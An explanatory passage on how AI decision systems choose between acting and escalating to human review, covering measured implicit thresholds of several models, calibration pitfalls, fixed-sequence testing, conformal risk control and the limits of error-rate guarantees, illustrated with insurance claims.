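Some systems have no explicit threshold and ask the model whether to act or escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on four main tasks, using records of real decisions. The models predicted whether guests would cancel hotel bookings, whether lenders would approve loans, whether people would label Wikipedia comments toxic, and which of two films a user would rate higher. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate.

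The prompt usually included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule in similar cases, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers varied this accuracy and recorded how often each model escalated. They fitted a straight line to each model's results and took the accuracy at which the line crossed 50% escalation as the model's implicit threshold.

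| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A threshold above 100% means the fitted line predicts escalation in most cases even at perfect accuracy. The prompts in this test did not mention costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But if an error costs four times as much as a review, GPT-5-mini escalates far too rarely and both Llama models far too often. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

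The researchers then removed the statement about accuracy and used how often each model escalated to infer what accuracy it seemed to assume. These estimates averaged between 76% and 97%, depending on the model, while actual accuracy averaged 75% to 80%. Models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. The method is rough because it treats every change in escalation as a change in the model's estimate of its accuracy, and several models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose.

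GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual 78%, but its errors ranged from 38 points too low on some loan decisions to 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments. The theorem about biased estimates doesn't cover these errors because it assumes the same bias in every case.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tried to move two models towards a 75% threshold, which is correct when an error is four times as bad as escalating. The table shows how often the models made the right choice between acting and escalating.

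| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With the cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers showing how to take the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. The model then chose correctly in almost every test, including every test on film ratings, which were not in its training data.

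When the researchers removed the accuracy statement from the prompt, the share of correct choices fell to about 84% across all cost ratios and to between 48% and 68% at a ratio of 4. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up an accuracy figure, typically 75% to 85%, that tended to be too high. Training had taught it to apply the cost rule, which a line of ordinary code can do, but had not taught it to estimate its own accuracy.

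### A threshold that missed its target

Organisations often choose a threshold to limit the share of automatic decisions that are wrong. Nandakishore (2026), in *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor*, tested this approach on a version of Laya trained for four kinds of office work: checking records of AI agents' actions, customer service, invoices and security incidents. Each of 400 cases required five decisions. Following a procedure fixed in advance, he used half the cases to calibrate the scores and choose a threshold, and the other half to test the result.

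Before calibration, the model was underconfident. Its average confidence on the full set was 0.55, but 77% of its decisions were right. A threshold of 0.70 let through only 18.8% of the test decisions, of which 99.5% were right. After calibration, the same threshold let through 67.2%.

The lowest threshold that met the target of at most 10% errors among the decisions that passed was 0.70. At that threshold, the error rate was 9.2% on the calibration half and 14.0% on the new cases.

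The measured error was too low because Nandakishore had fitted an isotonic calibration and chosen the threshold on the same 1,000 decisions. The fitted curves were flexible enough to push many of the wrong decisions in that sample below the threshold. The new cases were not harder. If the decisions had been ranked by the original confidence, the same share of automatic decisions would have contained 14.3% errors on the calibration half and 12.7% on the new half.

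He later worked out what two other procedures would have done. The first replaced the isotonic curves with a single temperature, which has only one number to fit. It would have given an error rate of 9.4% on the calibration half and 10.0% on the new cases, while letting through 60% of decisions. The second kept the isotonic curves but required the upper end of a confidence interval for the error rate to be below 10%. It would have chosen a threshold of 0.80 instead of 0.70, because the upper limit at 0.70 was 11.6%. The error rate on new cases would then have been 10.1%, with 53% of decisions passing.

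When Nandakishore repeated the study with a newly trained model, the gap was smaller, with an error rate of 8.7% on the fitting data and 10.3% on new cases. An insurer can avoid the problem by fitting its regression on one set of claims and choosing the threshold on another.

The error rate also varied by type of work. With the threshold at 0.70, 14.7% of the automatic security decisions were wrong, compared with 8.6% for invoices. Confidence also fell too little when information was missing. When Nandakishore removed the messages from customer service cases, accuracy fell from 80% to 33%, but average confidence fell by only 0.11. The error and accuracy figures all measure agreement with labels from another language model, so they may not match what a human expert would find.

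### Guarantees on the error rate

Even with separate data, a threshold can look better on the labelled sample than it really is. Fixed-sequence testing limits the chance of this. Jung and colleagues use it as follows:

1. Choose a target error rate, such as 10%, and an acceptable chance of missing it, also 10% here.
2. Start with a strict threshold and count the labelled cases that pass and the errors among them.
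3. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate. This is the highest rate at which so few errors would still have at least a 10% chance of occurring.
4. If the bound is no higher than the target, try the next lower threshold. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that succeeded.

If 100 labelled cases pass, the method allows at most five errors among them. With 200 cases it allows 14, a higher rate, because a low error rate is less likely to be due to chance in a larger sample. Fewer than 22 cases can't satisfy the test even if all are right, so the sequence has to start at a threshold that at least 22 cases pass.

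The method misses its target only if it accepts a threshold whose true error rate is too high. It would first have to accept the earliest such threshold in the sequence, and the chance of that is at most 10%. The total risk is therefore at most 10%, however many thresholds the insurer tries.

Jung and colleagues tested the method on comparisons of summaries, with 500 labelled examples and a target of 90% agreement with people. They repeated the experiment 1,000 times with different random samples.

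| Choice of threshold | Experiments that met the target | Comparisons judged automatically |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, as if confidence were calibrated | 42.0% | 89.6% |
| Lowest threshold with measured error below 10% | 47.5% | 57.7% |
| Fixed-sequence testing | 90.8% | 55.7% |

The first two rows use GPT-4 Turbo alone. The last row uses two cheaper models first and GPT-4 Turbo only when their confidence is low, so the shares judged automatically are not strictly comparable. Still, choosing a threshold by its measured error failed in about half of the experiments, while the tested threshold failed in about one in eleven.

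The guarantee requires the labelled cases to be independent random draws from the same population as future cases, and the insurer must fix the score and the order of the thresholds before looking at those labels. The guarantee holds even if the score is uncalibrated or poor, but fewer cases will pass with a poor score.

### Error rates and costs

An error-rate target applies to the average of all the cases that pass, while the cost rule applies to each case separately. Suppose 600 claims have a 95% chance of being right and 400 have a 60% chance. Automating all 1,000 gives 81% accuracy, which meets a target of 75%. But each of the 400 weaker claims costs 80 euros in expected errors, and having a perfect reviewer check it would cost 50 euros. The cost rule would escalate those 400 claims and save 12,000 euros.

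An insurer could also limit wrong automatic decisions as a share of all claims, including the escalated ones. Lowering the threshold never reduces this share, so the insurer can use conformal risk control. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) applies this method to AI agents' tool calls. The method selects the most permissive threshold at which (labelled errors let through + 1) / (labelled cases + 1) is no higher than the target. With 999 labelled claims and a target of 5%, the insurer could let through at most 49 errors. This limits the expected error rate, so the threshold chosen from a particular sample can still produce an error rate above the target.

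That formula doesn't work for the error rate among automatic decisions only, because lowering the threshold can raise or lower this rate, depending on whether the additional answers let through are wrong or right. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an earlier method misses its target for this reason. The paper's own method starts from a threshold already shown to be safe on separate data and loosens it by a limited number of cases.

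Any of these guarantees can also hold overall but fail for one kind of claim, as with Laya's security decisions. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* sets a separate threshold for each type of field in a tool call and pools the high-risk types that can't be certified individually. An insurer could likewise set separate thresholds for windscreen repairs and disputed liability if it had enough labelled claims of each kind.

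### Limits on what a guarantee can achieve

Some targets require escalating a large share of cases, however good the score is. Let μ be the share of all recommendations that are wrong and α the highest acceptable error rate among automatic ones. In the best case, every escalated recommendation is a wrong one. If the insurer escalates a share *e*, the remaining error rate is (μ − *e*) / (1 − *e*), and requiring this to be at most α gives

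*e* ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

An assistant that is wrong on 25% of claims must escalate at least 16.7% of its claims to reach a 10% error rate on the rest. With a real score, it will also escalate some correct claims, so the share will be higher.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, uses this minimum to explain why guarantees are often unachievable. He applied fixed-sequence testing to six open models and eight datasets, including information extraction and question answering. With error targets of up to 20%, the best of three versions of the test found an acceptable threshold in only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target. None of the 80 exceeded its target on the test data. The models were wrong too often on most tasks. Their average error rate was 80% on one dataset of questions that people had typed into Google.

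Kotte combined several scores using a logistic regression fitted on separate data, which keeps the guarantee valid. The combination improved the AUROC in 23 of 34 settings, but the average gain was only 0.004, and it never met a target that no individual score had met. For structured records, a field-completeness score had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.82 for a score based on token probabilities. These scores all describe the model's output, so a check for documents missing from a claims file might add more.

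The guarantees also no longer hold when the cases change. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, and the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 tests. Adjusting the threshold as outcomes came in did not reduce that number. The error rate never exceeded the target with a monitor that received the outcome of every case, including those the model had not answered, and stopped automatic answers whenever it could no longer certify the target. To run such a monitor, an insurer would have to check every claim that passed, not just a sample.
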